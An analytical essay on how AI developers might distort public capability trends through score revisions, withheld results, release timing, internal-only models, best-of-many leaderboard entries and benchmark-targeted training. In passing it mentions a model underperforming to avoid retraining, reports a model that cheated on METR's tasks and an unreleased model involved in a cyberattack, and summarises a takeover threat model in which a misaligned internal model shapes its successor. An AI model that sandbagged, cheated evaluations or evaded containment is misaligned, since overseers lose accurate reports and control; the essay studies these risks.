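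This is harder when both audiences use the same number. METR's time horizon impresses people who buy coding agents and is also evidence of how close AI is to automating research.

A growth-rate trigger makes the conflict easier to avoid, because a company can keep the slope ratio low by raising a score. Suppose an index rises 30 points in the two years before the break date and 15 points in the six months after it. The rates are 15 and 30 points a year, so the slope ratio is 2. If the company raises the score of the model at the break date by three points, the earlier rate becomes 16.5, the later rate becomes 24, and the ratio drops to 1.45. The company could gain those three points legitimately by re-running an old model with better tools, so outsiders could infer little about its motive from the revision.

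### Holding back to keep the next target low

State planners commonly used a factory's current output to set its next target, so a manager who did well one year faced a higher target the next. Economists call the resulting temptation to underproduce the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models the manager's problem as a trade-off between higher rewards now and more ambitious targets later.

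Weitzman assumed that the planner commits in advance to a rule for revising targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, dropped that assumption, which they thought unrealistic. In their model a firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a bonus per unit of output, observes what the firm produces, and then sets new terms for a second period. Once the planner knows that a firm is highly productive, the new terms leave the firm no surplus.

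A productive firm can produce its best output now and lose the later surplus, or hide its productivity by copying the output of a less productive firm and keep some of that surplus. It always hides if it gives up little today compared with the discounted later gain, and never hides if it gives up a lot. In between, it hides only some of the time. If it always hid, the planner would no longer conclude from low output that the firm was unproductive, and the later gain would be too small to make up for the loss today.

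The paper includes an example in which costs rise with the square of output. If the bonus stays the same in both periods, its formulas imply that hiding pays when

$$\delta > \frac{\theta_H - \theta_L}{\theta_H}$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight the firm gives to the second period relative to the first, and $\theta_H$ and $\theta_L$ are the high and low productivities. A firm with a 10% advantage hides it if $\delta$ is above about 0.09, while a firm twice as productive as the other type hides its advantage only if $\delta$ is above 0.5. The second-period gain from hiding grows in proportion to the productivity gap, but the first-period loss grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a firm is most tempted to hide a small advantage. By analogy, an AI company would be most tempted to understate a result when its model was only just over a threshold.

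Freixas and colleagues expected the effect to occur well beyond central planning. They mention an efficient firm whose regulator lowers its price, and research on how carmakers respond to emissions rules that change over time. A carmaker that shows it can cut emissions cheaply risks a stricter limit.

A regulator that used this year's scores to set next year's safeguards would create a ratchet. The EU's compute threshold does not create one, because it stays the same whatever a model scores. A slope ratio with a moving break date has partly the opposite effect of a ratchet, since rapid growth today lowers later ratios.

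The planner in the model never loses by committing to a revision rule in advance, since it could always commit to what it would have done anyway. Freixas and colleagues explain why planners rarely do this: a successor may not feel bound by the promise, detailed long-term plans are expensive, and new information may make the planner want to change course. All three problems apply to AI regulators, especially the last, because the tests go out of date within months.

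### The break-even chance of being caught

A simpler version of the trade-off includes the risk of exposure. Let $R$ be the cost of the later restrictions that a high score would bring, $\delta$ the discount on later costs, $B$ the present gain from a high score, $p$ the chance of being caught and $F$ the penalty. Understating pays if

$$\delta R > B + pF$$

With the invented values $R=100$, $\delta=0.9$, $B=40$ and $F=200$, understating saves 90 in later costs and gives up 40 now, for a net gain of 50 before any penalty. It is no longer worthwhile once the expected penalty exceeds 50, which happens when $p$ is above 25%. Other assumptions change this threshold considerably.

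| Change to the illustration | Understating pays while $p$ is below |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Only regulators care about the test ($B=0$) | 45% |
| The penalty is half as large ($F=100$) | 50% |
| The restrictions start later ($\delta=0.6$) | 10% |
| A company that is caught also faces the restrictions | 17% |
| A high score brings restrictions only half the time | 2.5% |

The danger test with no commercial value is the most worrying case for a regulator, because the company gives up nothing by scoring low on it. Weak enforcement pushes scores upward. If companies doubt that a high score will lead to restrictions, they have little reason to understate their capabilities but still have reason to exaggerate them. With $R$ at 20, for example, a company that could gain the same 40 by exaggerating would do so if $p$ were below 11%.

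The penalty includes legal fines, lost contracts and lost trust, and outsiders can only guess at its size. The inequality also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but a model that expected a high score to lead to retraining might have its own motive to score low.

### What a missing score implies

Companies can also leave a result out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) analyses a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. Suppose buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average. Sellers with better products then gain by disclosing, which lowers the average among the silent ones and gives the next-best sellers a reason to disclose too. This repeats until buyers treat silence as the worst possible news, and the seller's best response is to disclose everything.

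Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that each of the others is no better than the worst fact reported. A reader who sees ten benchmark results in a launch post could likewise assume that any unreported result is no better than the worst of the ten. But benchmarks fit the model only loosely, because Milgrom assumed that the facts were independent and equally informative.

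Full disclosure depends on the buyer being able to detect concealment. Milgrom suggested studying buyers who don't know how many facts the seller has, but did not do so himself. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. If investors can't tell whether a manager has such information, a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have no news.

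A small example shows how much cover this provides. Suppose a score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and let $u$ be the chance that the company has no score at all. The company publishes only if its score is higher than the value outsiders assign to silence, and in equilibrium that value is

$$100 \times \frac{\sqrt{u}}{1+\sqrt{u}}$$

If outsiders know that the company has a score, $u$ is zero and they treat silence as a score of zero. If they see even a 10% chance that no score exists, they treat silence as a score of 24, which lets the company hide almost a quarter of the possible results. At a 50% chance, they treat silence as a score of 41.

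In AI, it is often unclear why a result is missing. METR's limited capacity is enough to explain a missing time horizon, so the gap alone is no reason to suspect the developer. If companies had to disclose which tests they had run, they would find it harder to hide that they had withheld a result, even if the scores stayed private.

How to interpret a missing score also depends on the test. A customer should suspect that a missing coding score was low, while a regulator should suspect that a missing score on a weapons test was high. But a company can also test half-heartedly and truthfully report the low score it gets, and to detect that, the regulator has to know how the company ran the test.

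### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Companies care about the capability trend because other people act on it, and those actions can make the forecast wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this was fatal to economic forecasting. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts his argument that any forecast published with authority would cause activity that changed the outcome. This influence is now called performative prediction. It can be self-negating, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a jam there, or self-fulfilling. A forecast of rapid AI progress could attract the investment that makes it come true, or alarm governments into preventing that progress.

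Three later scholars answered Morgenstern by showing that a forecaster can allow for the reaction if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose AI will cross a dangerous threshold in two years if nobody reacts, but governments slow progress enough to delay the crossing by six months for each year that the published forecast falls short of four years. A forecast of two years would then be wrong because it would delay the crossing to three years, while a forecast of two years and eight months would cause an eight-month delay and so be correct.

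A policy that takes effect at a threshold breaks the smoothness condition. Suppose the crossing is two years away, and governments will impose a two-year pause only if the forecast is three years or less. A forecast of three years or less then delays the crossing to four years, while a longer forecast leaves it at two, so no forecast can be right. Under this rule, companies have the most to gain from shifting a forecast that is close to the cut-off. In the earlier eight-model example, three lowered scores added almost a year to the expected wait, enough to move it past a nearby cut-off.

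Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how the predictions influence events. The proof uses a statistical standard of accuracy, under which predictions pass if a chosen set of tests can't distinguish them from real outcomes. This standard is weaker than requiring the right date for a single event. Perdomo also showed that accurate predictions are often undesirable. An example would be a forecast that sets off a race and correctly predicts its result.

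*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating these effects as a new name for Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The difference matters when working out why an AI forecast failed. Although both could produce the same unexpected data point, a company that tunes a model for a benchmark distorts the measurement, while a government that slows development in response to a forecast changes the capability itself.

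### Company earnings around zero

Company accounts provide a precedent for reported numbers being distorted around a threshold. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) examined the distribution of profits and losses across many companies, adjusted for company size. Without manipulation, the distribution should be smooth around zero, but they found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. Similarly, they found too few small year-on-year decreases in earnings and too many small increases.

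The explanation resembles the inequality above. A company gets roughly the same benefit from reporting any profit, however small, but the cost of manipulating the accounts rises with the amount. Manipulation is therefore worthwhile only for companies slightly below zero, which leaves a gap there. The method shows that some companies probably manipulated their accounts, but not which ones. Burgstahler and Eames (2003), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Losses and Earnings Decreases*, found that professional analysts expected the practice but also couldn't consistently tell which companies were doing it.

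Critics argued that the jump at zero came from how researchers had chosen their sample and adjusted for company size. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the critics' method hid the jump. The critics had used histogram bars of the same width for all companies, although the median market value ranged from $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of companies to nearly $2 billion in the largest. With widths matched to company size, the jump was statistically significant in all but the smallest quarter of companies, where the result was inconclusive.

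The cause of the jump is less certain. In *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) looked at accruals, the part of reported profit that doesn't come from cash flow and depends partly on managers' estimates. Companies with small profits had unusually high discretionary accruals, as manipulation would predict, but so did companies with small losses. The jump could also arise without manipulation if employees work harder when they have a clear goal, such as avoiding a loss. An AI team might likewise work harder to set a benchmark record, in which case its model would really be better.

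The jump later disappeared. Burgstahler and Chuk cite research that dates this to after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that tightened financial reporting, and take it as evidence that manipulation had caused the jump. But *Earnings management in the aftermath of the zero-earnings discontinuity disappearance*, which covers US companies from 2002 to 2011, found that companies on both sides of zero were still pushing their earnings up, so a smooth distribution is weak evidence of honesty. Clustering tests on AI scores would have even less data, because there are far fewer frontier models than company accounts.

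Companies also understate their earnings. IR Magazine's *One in five firms intentionally misrepresents earnings, say CFOs* (2016) reports a survey of 375 chief financial officers, who believed that up to a fifth of companies misrepresented their earnings, by about 10 cents on the dollar. They believed most of the misrepresentation was upward, but about a third was downward. These are executives' opinions about other companies, so they are better evidence that both practices exist than of how common each one is.

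### Reasons to doubt that AI companies do the same

Competition may remove much of the motive for hiding ability. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran an experiment on the ratchet effect, in which workers hide their ability because employers respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The effect was substantial without competition and nearly vanished with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. An AI company likewise loses customers if it hides how good its product is. But a company whose model scores high on a weapons test can't switch to a more lenient regulator in the same country, so competition does little to discourage hiding that ability. Competition also makes exaggerating commercial scores more tempting.

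Leaks raise $p$, the chance of being caught. If each insider had an independent 1% chance of exposing a distortion, 29 insiders would bring $p$ above 25%. Outsiders can also repeat the tests once a model is public. But the distortions that are hardest to detect need few insiders. An engineer who sets a tight token limit for a test of dangerous capabilities may have an ordinary budget reason, and colleagues may never see anything to report.

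Reputation matters most to companies that sell themselves as trustworthy. But distortion harms their reputation only if outsiders can distinguish it from noise, which is difficult because a single score has wide error bars.

Staff who care about safety might refuse to help distort a trend, or might tell the public about it. But some might sincerely want to keep a strong result quiet because they fear a race between companies.

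The best-documented case so far supports those who doubt that developers distort capability trends. Anthropic published the inconvenient slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview along with the convenient one. Either honest staff or an expectation that outsiders would check could explain this.

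## Withholding, delaying and timing model releases

A developer can change the public capability trend without altering any scores, because it decides when outsiders can use its models. METR's chart covers public models and dates each one by its release. If a company withholds its best model, forecasters fit their trend line to the next best model.

### What a delay does to the line

Suppose a developer's capability, measured in doublings, grows by $b$ a month, and the developer holds each finished model back for $L$ months. A model finished in month $s$ has capability $a + bs$ and comes out in month $t = s + L$, so outsiders see

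$$y = a + b(t - L)$$

This is the same line moved $L$ months to the right. Its slope is still $b$, so no one can infer the lag from the slope, however long the record is. Forecasts of when the public will get a given capability stay correct, but the developer will already have had it for $L$ months.

If the lag itself grows by $g$ months for every month of development, then $L = L_0 + gs$ and $t = L_0 + (1+g)s$. The public slope falls to

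$$\frac{b}{1+g}$$

If doublings take four months inside the company and the lag grows by two months a year, $g$ is one sixth and the public sees a doubling every 4.7 months. Nine doublings then take 36 months inside the company and 42 in the public record. Every case in the table starts with a six-month lag.

| What happens to the six-month lag | Public doubling time (months) | Internal lead after three years (doublings) |
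|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Grows by two months a year | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Grows by six months a year | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Shrinks by two months a year | 3.3 | 0 |

A small change in the release delay can affect a growth-rate trigger that uses public data. If a developer's pace has risen to 2.2 times its earlier rate, lengthening the delay by about five weeks each year lowers the slope ratio to 2. A company's own trigger avoids this problem if the company scores its internal models and uses their completion dates.

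Withholding models can hide a real acceleration, and clearing the backlog later can produce a false one because the public frontier jumps. Suppose a developer has always released its models six months late, then releases its newest model without delay. The frontier rises by an extra 1.5 doublings, which nearly triples the time horizon, although the pace of progress inside the company hasn't changed. If the analyst places the trend break at the previous release, $T$ months earlier, the earlier formula for a one-off jump gives a slope ratio of $1 + L/T$, where $L$ is the delay in months. Clearing a six-month backlog over six months gives a ratio of 2.

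### How far internal models are ahead

METR's Frontier Risk Report of 19 May 2026 compared public and internal models for the period from mid-February to mid-March. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's results, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR judged that the best internal models likely had one of 16 hours or more. The 80% time horizons were about 1.5 hours for public models and 3 to 4 hours for internal ones.

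METR's current fit gives a doubling time of 129 days, so the difference between 12 hours and 16 is equivalent to a little under two months of progress. That is a minimum, because METR's task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The 80% figures are well within the suite's range and imply a gap of four to six months. But the public model's figure had an interval from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. If the true value were at the top of that interval, an internal model at three hours would be only about three weeks ahead.

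A single model may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, and METR later estimated an early version's horizons at about 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours. The comparison's data were also two months old when METR published it, which is half the doubling time at METR's rate.

Delays before release used to be longer, by one informal account. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research notes that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. He thinks competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. He estimates that access to one company's private information is now about as useful as seeing 2.5 months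 into the future. That estimate covers everything an insider learns, including safety methods and how colleagues behave under pressure, so it doesn't directly measure the capability gap between internal and released models.

These figures also start from different events. The GPT-4 figure starts at the end of pretraining, when the model still needed months of further work. The o1 figure starts with the first reports of a precursor called Q*, and the Mythos Preview figure starts with internal use. A table of such lags could show a trend that came entirely from the choice of starting points.

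If the lag did shrink, some of the apparent acceleration in public models came from faster release. Suppose the lag fell from seven months for a model released in March 2023 to one month for a model released three years later. Those 36 months of releases would cover 42 months of development, so public progress would look 17% faster than progress inside the companies. That is too little to explain a change from seven-month to four-month doublings, but it is a larger effect than errors in human task times had in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, where they changed the slope by 10%.

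Many researchers expect the gap to widen. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample probably leans towards people who already took the subject seriously, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and some were found through literature searches on recursive self-improvement.

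Shlegeris also thinks the gap could widen if one company pulls far enough ahead to stop worrying about competitors' releases. The public trend would then be least reliable when progress was fastest.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview shows that access to a model and information about it do not always go together. Early signs of the model's capabilities worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had held such a review. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic gave selected organisations that maintain important software access to the model for cybersecurity work only, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

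Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use the same skills. Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so the decision was discretionary.

The company published a full system card anyway, its first for a model it had not put on general sale. Forecasters could therefore add the model's scores to their trend lines six weeks after staff started using it, while most people still had no access. This makes the case a poor example of hiding progress.

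Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sold to everyone, was clearly weaker than the restricted Mythos Preview. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, R&D World lists 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.5 used Opus 4.7 as the Claude model in its comparisons, so its readers would not have seen how far ahead Mythos Preview was.

Differences between versions of Mythos Preview added to the confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, the version that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, and an early version of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5. Some evaluators had tested only the early version, which helps explain why some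 commentators thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal.

METR's data point has a similar problem, because it pairs an early version's time horizon with an April release date. If the finished model was also better at METR's tasks, the point is too low for its date.

In June, Anthropic released a successor in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Lasting public access to a model of this class began 127 days after staff first used Mythos Preview, which is about the time METR's time horizon takes to double. The government's export controls caused the last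 19 days of that delay.

### Partial releases and convenient dates

A government can also ask for a limited release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the model to around 20 companies that the US government had approved. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to design a process for vetting models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that this process did not exist yet, and that OpenAI said it had staggered the release at the government's request, though this was not how it preferred to release models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed that the government had cleared the wider launch, saying OpenAI didn't need permission.

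According to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), general release was due on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. That gap is about a tenth of the time horizon's doubling time, so it would hardly move a trend line. METR published its evaluation on the day of the limited launch. It could not report a reliable time horizon, but only because the model had cheated on the tasks.

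Companies can also sell a weaker version of a model and keep the original private. One researcher told Field and colleagues that developers would train a large model, use it to train cheaper ones, and release only those. Training models this way, called distillation, saves computing power, and keeping the original private makes it harder for competitors to copy. The public trend keeps its slope if the released version is always the same number of doublings weaker, as it does with a constant lag, but flattens if the gap grows with each generation.

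A developer can release a weaker version of its product without changing the underlying model. Anthropic, for example, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. If outside evaluators can use only a configuration with stricter safeguards, refusals may count as failures and lower the score on sensitive tasks. The score would then understate the capabilities available to the company, even though it is accurate for the version customers use.

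A company could also time releases around a rule or a reporting date. New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires developers to publish a risk assessment before releasing a frontier model. A developer could avoid that requirement by releasing a model in December, or miss the cut-off for an end-of-year forecast by waiting until January. For instance, a delay of a few days could change the outcome of Cotra's forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026.

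Periodic reports leave similar gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August but covered events only up to 15 July. The report could therefore have left out a model that staff began using on 16 July. Such a cut-off gives people time to write and check a long document. No public evidence shows that any developer has timed a release to avoid a rule or influence a forecast.

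### Models that companies never release

Some models stay internal permanently. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes these from models that companies use internally before release. Anthropic appears to have done this with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and OpenAI with GPT-5.5. Permanently internal models have no release date, so they don't appear on charts of public models.

Anthropic revealed two such models in its August 2026 risk report. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory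 models without intending to release them.

The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects the AECI understates Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic didn't train it in the full range of skills a commercial product needs.

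Mowshowitz's guess fits both results, although the newer Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview on the research test, so small differences on that test may not mean much. If the guess is right, a general index could miss progress in the ability that matters most for automated AI research. A company would have no commercial reason to make a model built for that research good at everything else, so the model's index score could stay close to the public trend while its usefulness for research rose much faster.

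Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a scheduled report, but outsiders might never have heard of a comparable OpenAI model if it hadn't been involved in a cyberattack. The unreleased, unnamed model played a key role in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. OpenAI has since deactivated the model, Fortune (2026) reported.

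### Telling innocent delays from strategic ones

A company may have good reasons to hold a model back: the model could help criminals, cost too much to run, need stronger protection against theft, or still be in testing. But the company could also cite any of these to hide its real motive. Field and colleagues asked researchers why a company might keep a model that could speed up AI research. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was to avoid helping competitors. Limited computing power came up in 10 interviews, and one researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries. Security came up in 6 interviews.

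Delaying a model's release to deny competitors a research tool is self-interested, but it is not strategic shaping, because the decision doesn't depend on forecasts or triggers. Forecasters have to correct for the delay whatever its motive.

The evidence supports Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index shows a large advance in exploiting known flaws. The advance in finding new ones is less certain, because Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on looking for them. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The danger was real enough to explain the restriction, though the evidence doesn't rule out other motives.

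In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. It also paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September, OpenAI had confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model reached the critical level. A company that only wanted to hide its progress would have had little reason to announce the result or restrict its own staff.

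The reason for withholding Model 2 is harder to judge. Anthropic makes heavy internal use of the model, so running costs probably don't explain the decision. That use is consistent with Model 2 being a specialised research model, but also with Anthropic wanting to keep a useful tool from competitors. Anthropic disclosed the model's index score, which is evidence against an attempt to hide progress.

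| Reason for the delay | What would support it | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | Independent tests confirm the dangerous ability | The company releases the model without new safeguards once a deadline passes |
| High running costs | Staff have to ration their own use | Staff use it freely for routine work |
| Risk of theft | Few employees have access | Many employees and contractors have access |
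| Unfinished testing | Release follows soon after the tests end | Only models near a threshold take unusually long |

A developer can withhold a model and still publish its scores. Misuse, theft and running costs are reasons to restrict access to a model, but weak reasons to hide its benchmark results. If the developer publishes the scores and the date when internal use began, forecasters can place the model correctly on the capability trend even if nobody outside the company ever uses it.

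Some reasons for secrecy do apply to the scores. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that publishing details of internal models could alert competitors to a new training run or push them to speed up. Long agentic tests are also expensive and hard to run reliably. And a company may not have a score to publish. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that outsiders don't know whether companies test internal models as systematically as public ones.

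Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report results on a few public benchmarks after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. At METR's doubling time, a 90-day limit would mean that outsiders' information lagged the best internal models by at most about 0.7 doublings. They also want companies to disclose how internal models relate to public ones, which would show whether a product is a weakened copy of a better model. Companies would also report what share of internal computing goes to each, since a sudden rise in the internal models' share would suggest that the company had a strong model it wasn't selling. Sensitive details could go to regulators or auditors first and become public later.

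### Whether delay leaves society less prepared

Even an honest delay may do harm. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written around the end of June 2026, argues that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It describes how an AI takeover could happen when a company uses a model internally to build a more capable successor, and the first model's goals influence the successor's. If the first model is misaligned, or secretly loyal to a few people, the damage is done before anyone decides whether to release the successor.

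A safety check at public release would then come too late. The successor might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it, and competition would push the company to release it anyway. Meanwhile, the public and most officials would know less about what AI could do, outside safety researchers would have weaker models to study, and only a small group could use the best ones.

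The case for delaying a release is strongest when the concern is misuse. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) describes the time before release as an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders can use a new model to fix weaknesses before attackers get it. Project Glasswing worked roughly this way. Epoch AI found that reports of serious vulnerabilities across 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in usage credits may explain much of that rise, since older models could probably have found some of the same flaws. Still, the partners had time to fix the flaws before similar models became widely available.

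Releasing a model publicly also gives competitors a better tool for their own AI research and lets them train on the model's outputs. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that this could be the biggest disadvantage of early release, because it would speed up the whole field. It also accepts that delaying release may be good in the short term for models that could be catastrophically misused, and that a public delay might be a political step towards slowing development itself. It presents its overall conclusion as tentative.

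Much of the disagreement is about how well limited access and published scores can replace general use. Shlegeris points out that outside researchers had some idea of what Mythos Preview could do because Anthropic published its results. AI Futures Notes argues that a limited release misses most of the benefits, since wide use reveals abilities that tests miss and makes more people aware of them. A published score is nearly as useful as a release to a forecaster fitting a trend line, but probably not to a government trying to persuade voters that AI has changed.

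Public release triggers many of the requirements in the laws that AI Futures Notes criticises, which gives companies a reason to keep using a model internally while they complete the paperwork. Requirements that applied from the start of internal use would remove that incentive. They would also be closer to what OpenAI did in August, when concerns about Astra led it to restrict work inside the company as well as the release. Slowing internal work and release together does not necessarily widen the gap between internal and public models.

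## Choosing tests, training for them and reporting the best results

A developer that releases every model promptly can still change where its models fall on a capability chart, because scores also depend on how people test the models and what they train them to do. Some testing and training choices raise the trend line and others lower it, but many change the scores without changing the line's slope.

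### The best of many tries

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It converts the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their match-ups. Developers can enter unreleased variants of a model under invented names.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies used this option. The researchers combined data on 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers, with about 5,800 match-ups collected from the site between January and March 2025. They identified who had made the anonymous models from the models' answers about their own identity. Shortly before Meta released Llama 4, it had 27 private variants on the site, or 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main site. Arena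 published results only for models that became public, so a company could test many variants and show the result for only one. According to the paper's conference version, the company with 27 variants then released a model that ranked second.

A company can benefit from this through luck alone. Suppose it enters $n$ equally good variants, and each score is the true rating plus independent, normally distributed noise. If a single score has a chance $\Phi(x)$ of being less than $x$ standard deviations above the true rating, the best of the $n$ scores has a chance $\Phi(x)^n$. With 27 variants, the best score is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the true rating.

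Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by entering the same small model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% margins were about 21 points either way, so one standard deviation was about 11 points.

| Equally good variants | Best score, in standard deviations above the true rating | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
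| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 |

The paper's simulation produced larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about their size. It gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In its response, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points in the scores, which is plausible for a model with thousands of votes. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would need a standard deviation of about 65.

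Variants that differ that much really are different models, so most of the gain would be real. If noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the share of the winner's lead that comes from luck is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

With $\sigma = 11$ and $\tau = 20$, the best of 27 variants scores about 46 points above the average, and about 11 of those points are luck. So when the variants really differ, Arena is right that private testing mostly helps developers find their best one. But "best" means most popular with Arena's voters, and the company may release a different variant from the one that won.

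That happened with Llama 4, when Meta entered an experimental version that it had customised to appeal to human judges. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that the company's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena then added the downloadable version. The original entry's name included the word "Experimental", so Meta hadn't completely hidden the difference.

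Arena announced further changes after the paper. It planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would also label its model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. A developer that tests only ten avoids the label and still gets about three quarters of the gain from luck that it would get by testing 27. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by limiting developers to perhaps three variants at a time and publishing every variant's score. Arena had an interest in the outcome, and so did Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, which enters its own models.

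Reporting the best of many tries raises the latest score, but the effect levels off quickly. Going from one variant to 27 adds two standard deviations, while adding a third would take more than 400 variants. A company that starts doing this makes its trend line jump once. To keep the slope steeper for years, it would have to multiply the number of variants with every release. New votes also gradually remove the part of an Arena score that came from luck, but nothing similar corrects a benchmark result that a company runs privately and publishes once in a launch post.

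### Training for known tasks

A developer can also raise a score by training on tasks like those in the test. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from late 2025, points out that this could easily work on METR's time horizon. During 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of these tasks came from a collection whose topics are described in a public document. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, so a company could buy or generate similar problems and add them to its training data.

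Fourteen tasks spanning two doublings of length average seven per doubling, so a model that solves two more of them gains roughly 2/7 of a doubling, which makes its horizon about 22% longer. If horizons double every four months, that is about five weeks of progress. One commenter showed that small differences in overall score can also accompany large differences in horizon: Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's.

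The post doesn't claim that any company targeted METR's chart. Companies have commercial reasons to train models in coding and machine learning, and OpenAI had said openly that it was targeting such skills in its Codex models. This training also improves real ability, so it distorts the trend only to the extent that models improve more on METR's tasks than on the work those tasks represent.

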